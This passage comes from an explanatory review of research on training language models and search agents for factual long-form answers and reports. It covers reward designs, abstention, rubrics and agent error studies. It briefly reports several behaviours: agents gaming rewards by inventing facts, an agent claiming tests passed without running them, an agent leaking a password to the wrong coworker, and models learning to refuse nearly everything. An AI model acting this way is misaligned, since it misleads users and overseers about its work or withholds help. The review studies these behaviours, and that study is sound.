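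FactGRPO's published results are more impressive. Chen and colleagues trained the same Llama model and tested it on six sets of long-form prompts. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0, so the model had not merely learned to write less. The judge preferred its answers to the original model's 54% of the time.

Without the relevance term, precision was slightly higher, at 69.7%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. When the team instead added a small bonus for the number of supported claims, precision was highest, at 74.5%, but the preference rate was lowest, at 36.9%. Those answers had more general statements that were true but irrelevant.

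Chen and colleagues did not test the models on short questions in these experiments, and they used VeriScore for both the training reward and, in a different implementation, the final evaluation. The failed repeat does not refute their result, because it used 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and adapters instead of full training. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support. Luo, Peng and colleagues trained four models with FactGRPO's reward to compare with their own method, and measured the average F1 score on five long-form tests. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models got slightly worse.

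Training models on tasks that software can mark, such as maths and code, may also make their long answers less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had average long-form precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B. They suspect that reinforcement learning on maths and code is responsible, although the models in each pair differ in more than that training.

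### Fewer claims and fewer errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, report some of the largest gains for both short and long answers. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on a mixture of trivia questions, maths problems and requests for long answers. A quarter of the maths problems had no answer, and the models were supposed to recognise this.

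A correct short answer scored 1, declining scored 0.1 and a wrong answer scored 0. Guessing therefore had a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right, compared with two thirds under KnowRL. The results on SimpleQA fit this incentive. Qwen3-4B could answer very few of the questions correctly, so declining was usually the better choice. Its share of wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. Its share of correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 3.7% to 12.2%.

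On TriviaQA, an easier test whose training questions were part of the training mixture, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Its recall on SimpleQA did not improve, so the gain did not carry over even from one short-answer test to another. MiMo-7B first became more cautious, with its wrong answers on TriviaQA falling sharply during the first 40 training steps, and its correct answers began to rise steadily only later.

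For biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were accurate rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Multiplying these figures gives the average number of supported and unsupported claims in an answer:

| Model and test | Supported, before | Supported, after | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
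| Qwen3-4B, biographies (reasoning not scored) | 4.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In the top row, the trained model wrote more supported claims and far fewer unsupported ones, so shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement. In every other row, training removed true claims as well as false ones, but a larger share of the false ones. The two rows for Qwen3-4B's biographies come from versions of the same training that differ only in whether the reward covered a summary of the model's reasoning. Each version answered only 100 biography prompts, so the rise to 75.7% may not be typical.

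The share of biographies without any errors also rose, from 5% to 44%. But Wang and colleagues count a refusal as error-free, and Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of these prompts after training. If the 44% includes all of those refusals, only about 14% of the prompts produced a biography with no errors.

### Whether learned caution carries over

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned caution from short questions and then applied it to long answers. Their experiment can't establish this transfer because the training also included long answers.

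The long-answer reward may have taught the models to refuse more strongly than the short-answer reward did. A long answer earned 1 if it contained no unsupported claims and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for formatting errors. By this formula, a correctly formatted refusal with no claims would earn 0.8, while a detailed biography with one unsupported claim would earn nothing. Declining a short question earned only 0.1. The models could even have learned to refuse from the long prompts and then declined more short questions, which would be transfer from long answers to short ones.

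A run trained on the short questions alone would help settle this, but the team did not report one. The nearest equivalent is KnowRL in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, because its reward used only short questions and gave credit for declining. That model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions before training and 82% after, so it had learned almost no extra caution that could carry over. In four other KnowRL runs, with different settings, the model learned to refuse nearly everything, and Amatya and colleagues did not use those runs for the long tests.

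Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to abstain only in narrow circumstances. They trained a model on a set of prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. Seeing prompts both with and without the instruction may have taught it to treat the instruction as a signal to abstain. The team recommends that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation.

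Abstention can also fail to spread from one subject to another when the format stays the same. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes models trained on long answers about people, the plots of books and films, or medical terms. Before training, the researchers removed claims that seemed false from each example. If nothing remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. This table shows how often Mistral-7B then refused requests about each subject:

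| Trained on | Refused: biographies | Refused: plots | Refused: medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Biographies | 29% | 3% | 0% |
| Plots | 45% | 32% | 1% |
| Medical terms | 3% | 1% | 18% |

Training on plots made the model refuse to write many biographies, but training on biographies hardly changed how often it refused to describe plots. The 18% figure for medical terms varied widely between training runs. Gains in precision carried over to other topics more reliably than refusals did. After training on biographies, the model never refused to explain a medical term, but the precision of its explanations rose from 35% to 54%. The explanations also shrank from 66 claims to 24.

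Even when a model does abstain on long-form prompts, it may refuse the whole request instead of leaving out only the facts it doubts. Luo and colleagues trained models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong and found that average long-form scores fell steeply, from 65.6 to 30.2 for Qwen3-8B. Each refused prompt scores zero, so the models lost credit for facts they knew. In a biography, it is usually better to omit a doubtful date than to refuse to write it at all.

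### How much of the gain is brevity

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, researchers asked models to write long answers, split the answers into claims, kept some of the claims and trained the models on the result. The best version kept the claims that a probe predicted were true from the model's internal activity. A control kept the same number of claims but chose them at random, which helps to separate the effect of shorter training answers from the effect of better selection.

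| Training data | Mistral-7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Own answers, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own answers, claims the probe rated as true | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

These figures measure factual precision on biographies. About half of the gain for Mistral and Gemma, and a third for Llama 2, also appeared when the selection ignored whether the claims were true. Shorter answers and more refusals could explain that part. The rest of the gain came from choosing better claims, but the models still gave less information. Mistral's average number of claims fell from 63 to about 11, so it made fewer than half as many true claims as before, despite its much higher precision.

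The researchers also tried training on Wikipedia text, which is more accurate than the models' own answers, but this raised Mistral's precision to only 54.9%. They think the gain was small because Wikipedia contains many facts the model hasn't learned, and imitating them makes it more likely to state things it can't recall. Earlier work on short answers reached a similar conclusion, so the best training data for short and long answers may be more alike than one might expect.

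### Rewarding what an answer should contain

If a reward only punishes unsupported claims, a model can score well by saying very little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer should cover, and another model merged the lists. Each list separated required points from optional ones, which earned credit only after an answer had covered every required point.

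The team then trained models with different rewards. The results for Qwen3-4B are averages over four tests, two of which supply the model with source documents:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21% | 46% | 16 |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 12 |
| Rubric only | 10% | 55% | 36 |
| Support, rubric and a judge's preference | 27% | 50% | 25 |

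Rewarding support alone doubled the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, but the answers covered less of what they should have. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved both, partly because it added the two scores, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn credit for its content. In a smaller set of creative writing tests, rewarding support alone lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed competitor from 21% to 11%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 29%.

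These improvements came mainly from prompts that included the source text. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1% had no unsupported sentences, whichever reward was used in training. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the people. A better reward can teach a model to use a document more fully, but it can't give the model facts it never learned.

### Choosing among facts the model already has

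Luo and colleagues trained a reasoning model to judge which steps of its reasoning were reliable and leave the rest out of its answer. They had the model answer 5,000 questions from Reddit, used VeriScore to check each step of its reasoning, and labelled the steps as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to use only the reliable steps. They trained the model to produce the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

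Average F1 on five long-form tests rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers believe the gain came purely from better judgement of what to include, because the rewriting was not supposed to add facts. GPT-5 checked a sample of the rewritten answers and found that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of them, so a few may have contained new information.

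The three Qwen3 models whose answer lengths the team reported gave final answers that were 56% to 63% shorter than before. F1 could still rise because the team set *K* to the median across all the models' answers, so answers of medium length could already earn full recall. A reader who wanted the detail in the original answers might not consider the shorter ones an improvement.

The trained models also did better on PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Training on long answers therefore improved short ones, whereas developers who train on short questions hope for transfer in the other direction. Learning to tell reliable recollections from unreliable ones could plausibly help in both formats, since a model that considers two possible answers to a short question also has to choose between them.

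Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get more of a model's existing knowledge into its answers. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important claims it supported. During training, they rewarded the model for covering the checklist, and a second model scored how likely the claims in its answers were to be true. The team reports consistent gains for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whereas rewarding FActScore alone raised precision but lowered recall.

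Every fact on such a checklist had appeared in at least one of the base model's eight answers. Training can therefore raise recall on the checklist without teaching the model anything new, by making it more consistently state facts it previously got right only some of the time. This still helps users, who normally see one answer instead of eight.

Looking facts up helped much more than any of this training. On the biography test used by Luo and colleagues, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 43.5 to 54.7, while retrieved evidence raised the untrained model's score to 87.6.

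## Experiments that train search agents on short or long tasks

A model that can search doesn't have to remember every fact it states, so training can instead improve how it decides which queries to try, which pages to open and when to give up on a line of enquiry. Developers usually teach these skills with short-answer questions and hope the agent will also write better research reports.

### Why developers use short questions

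Software can check a short answer against a reference, however long the search took. To make the questions hard, developers build a network of linked facts from web pages, pick one item as the answer, and describe it only through its links to other items. A question based on the Brandvik biography might ask where the founder of Bergen's first institute for marine chemistry met a botanist. The agent has to identify Brandvik before it can find the answer, Oslo. In reinforcement learning, a run that ends with "Oslo" typically gets a reward of 1, and any other run gets 0.

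A report has no reference answer. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, add that reports can succeed or fail on several criteria, such as coverage, factual support and the handling of contradictions, and that the right criteria depend on the question. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main challenge in a report is to reconcile sources and organise the material, not to find scattered facts. Practice at finding short answers may therefore teach an agent little about either task.

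### How short-question agents score on reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) compared several such agents with its own, also called DR Tulu, on four long-form benchmarks. ScholarQA and ResearchQA contain scholarly questions, HealthBench contains health questions, and DeepResearch Bench requires reports on general topics. Language models graded the answers using rubrics that people had written or checked. The last column below leaves out ScholarQA, for reasons explained after the table.

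| System | Trained to search on | Average of four | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, simple retrieval | – | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-step search | – | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short questions | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Short questions | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short questions | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Mainly short questions | 50.0 | 51.2 |
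| DR Tulu-8B | Both, then long questions only | 65.6 | 58.0 |

Search-R1 and ASearcher did much worse than an ordinary Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval. But they started from older Qwen2.5 models, and the comparison doesn't include those models without the search training, so we can't tell whether the training damaged their report writing or they were already poor at it. The workflow also matters, since Qwen3-8B scored lower with multi-step search than with simple retrieval. WebExplorer, also trained on short questions, beat Qwen3-8B with either method.

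Part of the ScholarQA score is for citations. The earlier open agents produced none, so they got zero for that part. Without ScholarQA, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, which is still a substantial lead for a much smaller model.

Some agents may be able to do the research but not present it well. WebThinker-32B averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 with its developers' report-writing pipeline. Similarly, GPT-5 averaged 51.3 with DR Tulu's search tools and 65.8 with its own. These differences are as large as many of those between training methods.

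### Rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu also began as Qwen3-8B. Shao and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 16,000 research runs by GPT-5, some on long questions and some on short ones. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 long questions, with a scoring method they call evolving rubrics:

1. Before training, software searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes an initial list of criteria. For some questions, the team used criteria from an existing dataset instead.
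2. During training, DR Tulu researches the same question several times and writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the material the agent found and the current criteria, then adds new ones. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the list doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying whole passages to make citations look accurate.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. These marks feed into the reward.
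5. Software removes added criteria on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores varied most.

If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>* and an answer gets the mark *j<sub>k</sub>* on it, the rubric score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

Suppose the question is how marine chemistry developed in Bergen, and the grading criteria are that the answer explains why Brandvik moved there (weight 2), describes her institute's work (weight 1) and copies from its sources (weight −1). An answer that explains the move fully, describes the work partly and copies several passages scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3, or 0.5. If it also gives the wrong founding year, the score stays the same, because no criterion covers the year.

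Showing GPT-4.1 search results lets it write criteria about specific facts, and this seems to help a little. In one experiment, the team took an agent with an average long-form score of 54.7 and trained it for 500 steps with fixed criteria. The score rose to 56.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria using search results, 55.6 when it wrote them without search results, and 54.8 when every question had the same general criteria. In longer runs, allowing the criteria to change raised the score by up to two points.

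Most of DR Tulu's improvement came from imitating GPT-5, which raised its average from 31.9 to about 54. Reinforcement learning added roughly another 12 points. So the difference between DR Tulu and the agents trained on short questions reflects a strong teacher as well as longer training tasks.

### Which examples helped

The imitation stage is a fairer test of the two formats because Shao and colleagues changed the training examples while keeping the starting model, teacher and tools the same. Removing the long examples substantially lowered scores on all the long benchmarks. Removing the short examples barely affected those scores but noticeably lowered scores on short benchmarks such as 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The team concludes that short-form training alone "does not reliably transfer to open-ended deep research".

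That conclusion is reasonable for imitation learning, but in the same experiment each format needed some examples of its own, so long examples could not fully replace short ones. The result doesn't support the stronger claim that skills transfer easily from long tasks to short ones but not the other way.

An agent may not need many long examples, though. Training on 5% of the full mixture, or about 800 runs, considerably improved scores on the long benchmarks, and scores largely levelled off once the team used half of the mixture. This result and WebThinker's improvement in report mode suggest that agents trained on short questions partly lack easily taught skills, such as laying out a report and citing sources.

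### From long tasks to short answers

The evidence for an asymmetry comes mostly from the next stage, reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long questions, but its average on three short tests still rose from 58.0 to 61.3. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. It extended evolving rubrics to score an agent's planning, research, review and final answer separately. Reinforcement learning on long questions raised the agent's long-form average from 49.2 to 55.5 and its short-form average from 67.8 to 73.5.

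| Short test | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after | RubricEM, before | RubricEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | – | – | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

Nearly all of the gain came from tests that require extended searching. On SimpleQA, where one good search often finds the answer, DR Tulu answered only about four more questions per 1,000 correctly. Training on long tasks seems to have made the agents more persistent or better organised.

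The DR Tulu figures in the table come from a version trained for 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues tested one trained for 1,900 steps, and it scored 80.1 on SimpleQA, so the gain may grow with more training. But they compared it with the scores Shao and colleagues published for the earlier stage, and the two teams may have used different settings. Changing the search tools alone can make a larger difference than the extra training appeared to make. Without any extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5 on SimpleQA with DR Tulu's tools and 84.0 with RubricEM's.

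Both agents had also practised on short questions during the imitation stage, so neither experiment tests an agent trained only on long tasks. Reinforcement learning may have improved the agents' searching in general, while the imitation examples taught them to give brief answers.

Neither team ran the opposite experiment, which would train the same starting checkpoint with reinforcement learning on short questions only and then test the agent on reports. The apparent asymmetry therefore comes from comparing two different kinds of training. Short examples failed to improve reports during imitation, while long questions improved short answers during reinforcement learning. No published study seems to have given one agent equal amounts of reinforcement learning on each format and then tested it on both.

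### When short questions did improve reports

The clearest counterexample comes from Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*. They trained Tongyi DeepResearch to divide a task into parts and delegate them to copies of itself, each with its own limited context. Every training question had a short answer, and the team kept a run only if its final answer was correct. The agent nevertheless did better on all four of the long-form benchmarks that Shao and colleagues had used:

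| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | SearchSwarm | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 46.5 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| Average | 50.0 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

Without ScholarQA, SearchSwarm averages 59.1 and DR Tulu 58.0. This shows that an agent can write competitive reports without any open-ended questions in this last stage of training. It doesn't show that SearchSwarm's training was better, because SearchSwarm is a larger model and Lan and colleagues used only 200 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA.

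The questions were short, but the main agent had to explain each answer fully and cite sources in the text, and its copies had to return detailed reports with citations. These requirements probably explain much of the 32.7-point gain on ScholarQA, where the original agent had lost marks for citing nothing. Lan and colleagues also credit the practice at dividing up a problem, but they did not test the two factors separately. Training another version on the same runs, with each response cut down to its short final answer, would show how much the written explanations mattered.

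The gain may also reflect the systems that produced the training runs, since SearchSwarm learned by imitating those runs and some came from a stronger model paired with a weaker helper. The baseline scores for Tongyi DeepResearch exactly match those in *DR Tulu*, which suggests that the team took them from there instead of retesting the model under the team's own conditions.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, compare models with fewer differences in the test setup. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model of the same size, through the same simple search workflow on DeepResearch Bench. Tongyi scored 40.5 and Qwen 35.0. After the same reinforcement learning on reports, they scored 45.2 and 41.0. Tongyi kept most of its lead, so its earlier training as a search agent apparently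 had a benefit that report training did not replace. However, that earlier training covered more than short questions, and the benchmark has only 100 prompts.

Systems that are good at finding short answers also tend to score well on reports. *Search More, Think Less* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 16 systems on both BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, and the rank correlation calculated from them is 0.86. This is much higher than the correlations in the FACTS suite, but general ability could account for it. The scores also come from several sources, which can disagree. Tongyi DeepResearch scores 45.7 on DeepResearch Bench in this list and 40.6 in *DR Tulu*, a difference larger than the gains from some of the training methods described here.

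*Search More, Think Less* trained an agent on both long and short examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct short answers. The resulting agent's reports scored 45.9. The team did not publish report scores from before the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether that stage made the reports better, worse or neither.

### Rewarding the evidence for a short answer

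What an agent learns depends on the reward as well as the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining the Evidence* that an agent can earn full reward by checking only some of the clues in a question, or by inventing a fact that happens to lead to the right answer. Training then makes both behaviours more likely.

Their alternative splits each question into the separate facts an agent should establish. In the Brandvik question, these would include who founded the institute and where she met the botanist. An agent gets credit for a fact only if its response names the people or things involved, a cited page supports the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the answer. A correct final answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many facts the agent established compared with its best attempt at the same question, while a wrong answer earns nothing.

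Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 30-billion-parameter agent, one with this reward and one with a reward for correct answers only. Both trained with a context limit of 64,000 tokens. The table gives their accuracy on BrowseComp at that limit and at twice that limit:

| Agent | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 16.0% | 18.9% |
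| Reward for the answer and its evidence | 17.9% | 24.8% |

With the answer-only reward, the agent improved at the length it had trained on but did slightly worse than the original on longer searches for the same kind of answer. The agent rewarded for evidence improved at both lengths, and the team reports that agents trained this way also generalised well to open-ended research. In both this experiment and SearchSwarm, developers kept short questions for convenience but made the agent practise something closer to a report.

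### Better reports or more accurate ones

Most of the long-form scores in these experiments measure overall report quality, and factual accuracy is only one part of it. The main DeepResearch Bench score covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. Some developers train agents on almost the same criteria. In *O-Researcher* (2026), most of the reward comes from a judge that scores comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with no separate criterion for factual accuracy.

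DR Tulu averaged 65.6, compared with 51.3 for GPT-5 using the same search tools. It is hard to attribute this gap to greater accuracy, because DR Tulu is a small model that learned from GPT-5's runs. Shao and colleagues also tested both models on 47 questions about genetic diseases for which experts had listed the facts a report should contain, and GPT-5 recovered more of those facts.

Human preferences don't necessarily solve this problem. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics that matched experts' choices between two reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the choices could teach the model which of two apparently sound reports people preferred, but little about how heavily to penalise an obvious mistake.

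Citation checks come closer to measuring accuracy than report-quality scores do, and the two can show different gains. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) used DeepResearch Bench to test an agent trained with reinforcement learning. Its report quality was only slightly higher than that of an agent using a standard search loop (43.6 compared with 42.2). Its citation accuracy rose more, to 32.3% compared with 23.8%, but about two thirds of its citations still failed the check.

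Zhu and colleagues found that report quality and the share of valid citations sometimes moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from Reddit and used it to run an existing research agent. With a standard reinforcement learning method, quality fell from 32.0 to 30.0, while valid citations rose from 36% to 52%. With a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, quality rose to 35.9 and valid citations fell to 31%.

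Training on long tasks can also lower report quality, as the standard method did in three of four combinations of two models and two research agents. Zhu and colleagues got better results by training one model both to write reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. This raised quality in all four combinations, by 2.5 to 5.0 points, and increased the share of valid citations in each.

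## Step-by-step studies of errors in agents

Researchers read an agent's trajectory, the full record of its plans, tool calls, tool results and output, to find out whether a false sentence in a report came from a bad search, a misread page or a careless summary. The score for the finished report can't show this. Many of the errors researchers find this way have no equivalent in a question-and-answer test.

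*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message several coworkers about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

This table gives invented examples of four factual errors an agent can make:

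| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a tool result | A page dates Brandvik's institute to 1953, and the agent writes 1935 | The page |
| Inventing part of the environment | The agent clicks a button that doesn't exist | The screen |
| Citing a page that doesn't support the sentence | The page mentions Brandvik but not her move to Bergen | The cited page |
| Reporting work it didn't do | The agent writes that all tests passed, but it never ran them | The log of its actions |

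A closed-book question tests none of these, because it gives the model nothing to read or do. A model could answer every SimpleQA question correctly and still be wrong about which chat is open, since that fact didn't exist until the task began.

Memory can still affect an agent's output. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* describes agents that fill gaps in a report from memory when they haven't found enough evidence. An agent with better recall would fill more of those gaps with true statements, but its sources wouldn't support them.

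### Freezing an agent before a risky decision

Two runs of the same agent soon diverge, which makes it hard to compare how different models handle the same decision. Zhang and colleagues solved this by testing models on saved snapshots. They ran agents on existing tests of web browsing, office work and programming, and looked for moments likely to cause a mistake. At each one, they saved the instructions, the history and the current screen, then asked other models for the next action. They also had the model o4-mini create variants by changing details on the screen.

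Every snapshot contained enough information for a sound decision. For example, if a user had asked the agent to fill in a field that didn't exist, the agent could see that the field was missing and report the problem. A judge, also o4-mini, labelled each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. It labelled an action incomplete if the agent kept looking for the missing field without inventing it or reporting the problem.

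Among models that completed the whole test, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. Rates also varied widely by situation. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of the snapshots with an impossible goal but in none with a distracting pop-up. In another kind of snapshot, a colleague asked a question that the agent had no information to answer, and one agent made up an estimate of one to two weeks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for conversation encourages models to supply plausible details like this.

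These rates don't measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the team chose moments that had already led agents into errors. The judge also matched human labels on only 76% of 160 examples, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

The study includes no short-answer scores, so it doesn't test whether short-answer accuracy carries over to agent tasks. Three of its models also appear in the HalluLens table. GPT-4o got 53% of the short questions right and hallucinated in 34% of the snapshots, compared with 40% and 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 30% and 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models with better recall hallucinated actions less often, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the two Llama models' hallucination rates are almost tied. In the Qwen2.5 family, the hallucination rate fell from 42% at 7 billion parameters to 32% at 32 billion,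 then stayed about the same at 72 billion (33%), although larger models usually recall more facts.

### Finding the first wrong step

Some errors show up only over a whole run. Suppose an agent is asked the earlier question about where the founder of Bergen's marine chemistry institute met a botanist. It searches for "Ilse Brandt" by mistake, reads a page about her correctly and answers "Vienna". Every step after the search is faithful to what the agent read. A SimpleQA grader would just mark the answer incorrect.

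In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find where such errors began. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of them ended in a wrong answer. In 183 of the trajectories, the agent was trying to answer a SimpleQA question.

A step is responsible for a wrong answer if correcting it would have led to the right one. If *y* is the agent's answer, *a* is the right answer, and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the answer the agent would have given after a correction at step *t*, the first responsible step is

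$$t_{\text{first}}=\min\{t:\;y\neq a\ \text{ and }\ y_t=a\}.$$

Annotators looked for the step responsible for each hallucination by tracing errors backwards, with suggestions from language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed in 99% of cases on whether the trajectory contained a hallucination, but in only 78% on which step was responsible.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step responsible for the error 41.1% of the time when it saw the whole trajectory, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Models had the most trouble with tool errors, such as a missing call or a wrong setting. The five proprietary models found only 11.6% of these on average. Longer trajectories were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40% of trajectories with up to five steps and 24% of those with at least 11. Reading one step at a time raised GPT-5's overall score from 32.7%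 to 42.7%, but more than tripled the amount of text it had to process.

Liu and colleagues made the test harder by discarding every trajectory on which four models agreed. They then included the same four models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the test. They also deliberately balanced the kinds of error, so the dataset can't show which kinds are most common. It measures how well models diagnose errors in other agents' work, not how often they make errors. It also doesn't test transfer, because it lacks closed-book scores for the agents.

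### Errors across a research task

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, come closer to testing transfer because they measured both short-answer accuracy and errors during research. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks, half open-ended and half requiring a short answer. The team created 25 of the short-answer questions by changing a detail in a solvable question so that it had no correct answer, which an agent had to recognise.

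The team split each trajectory into planned actions and claims, then compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved. They counted a claim as fabricated if none of those documents supported it, even if it was true. They counted it as misattributed if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did.

| Agent | Correct when an answer exists | Correct when none exists | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
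|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 10.6% | 21.4% |

The two agents that got the most answerable questions right, from OpenAI and Grok, also had the highest fabrication rates. The rank correlation between the first and third columns is about 0.5, whereas we would expect a negative correlation if accuracy on short answers carried over to research. This is weak evidence against transfer, because it comes from only six agents and 25 answerable questions. The agents could also search, so their short-answer scores measure their ability to find facts as well as remember them.

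Salesforce's agent had the highest accuracy over all 50 short questions, at 40%, but got none of the answerable ones right. It reported that 80% of the questions had no answer, which raised its accuracy because half of them had none.

The fabrication rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, since Zhan and colleagues chose most of the tasks because two other agents had trouble with them. Their claim checker was also wrong on about 13% of a set of scientific claims, an error rate as large as most of the fabrication rates in the table.

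Some errors began in planning. An agent asked to find a full-time job, for example, might search for any job. The five agents whose plans were visible left between 4% (OpenAI's) and 28% (Salesforce's) of user requirements unaddressed.

Agents also overlooked relevant evidence that they had already retrieved. To measure this, the team grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and ranked the groups by relevance. An ignored group adds a penalty of

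$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\text{passages in the group}\times\text{less relevant groups used}}{\text{relevance rank}}.$$

If an agent ignores six passages in the second most relevant group but uses three less relevant groups, the penalty is 6 × 3/2, or 9. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, agents ignored 84% of small groups and 74% of large ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer information that sources repeat. However, a group counts as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so agents would ignore large groups less often even if they picked passages at random.

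Errors rarely spread through the agents' plans, and fewer than 2% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucinated claim. Zhan and colleagues still treat spreading errors as a major cause of failure, partly because more than 57% of the errors that led to others in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs came in the first third of the run. But an early error has more steps left in which to reappear, so this pattern doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable at the start.

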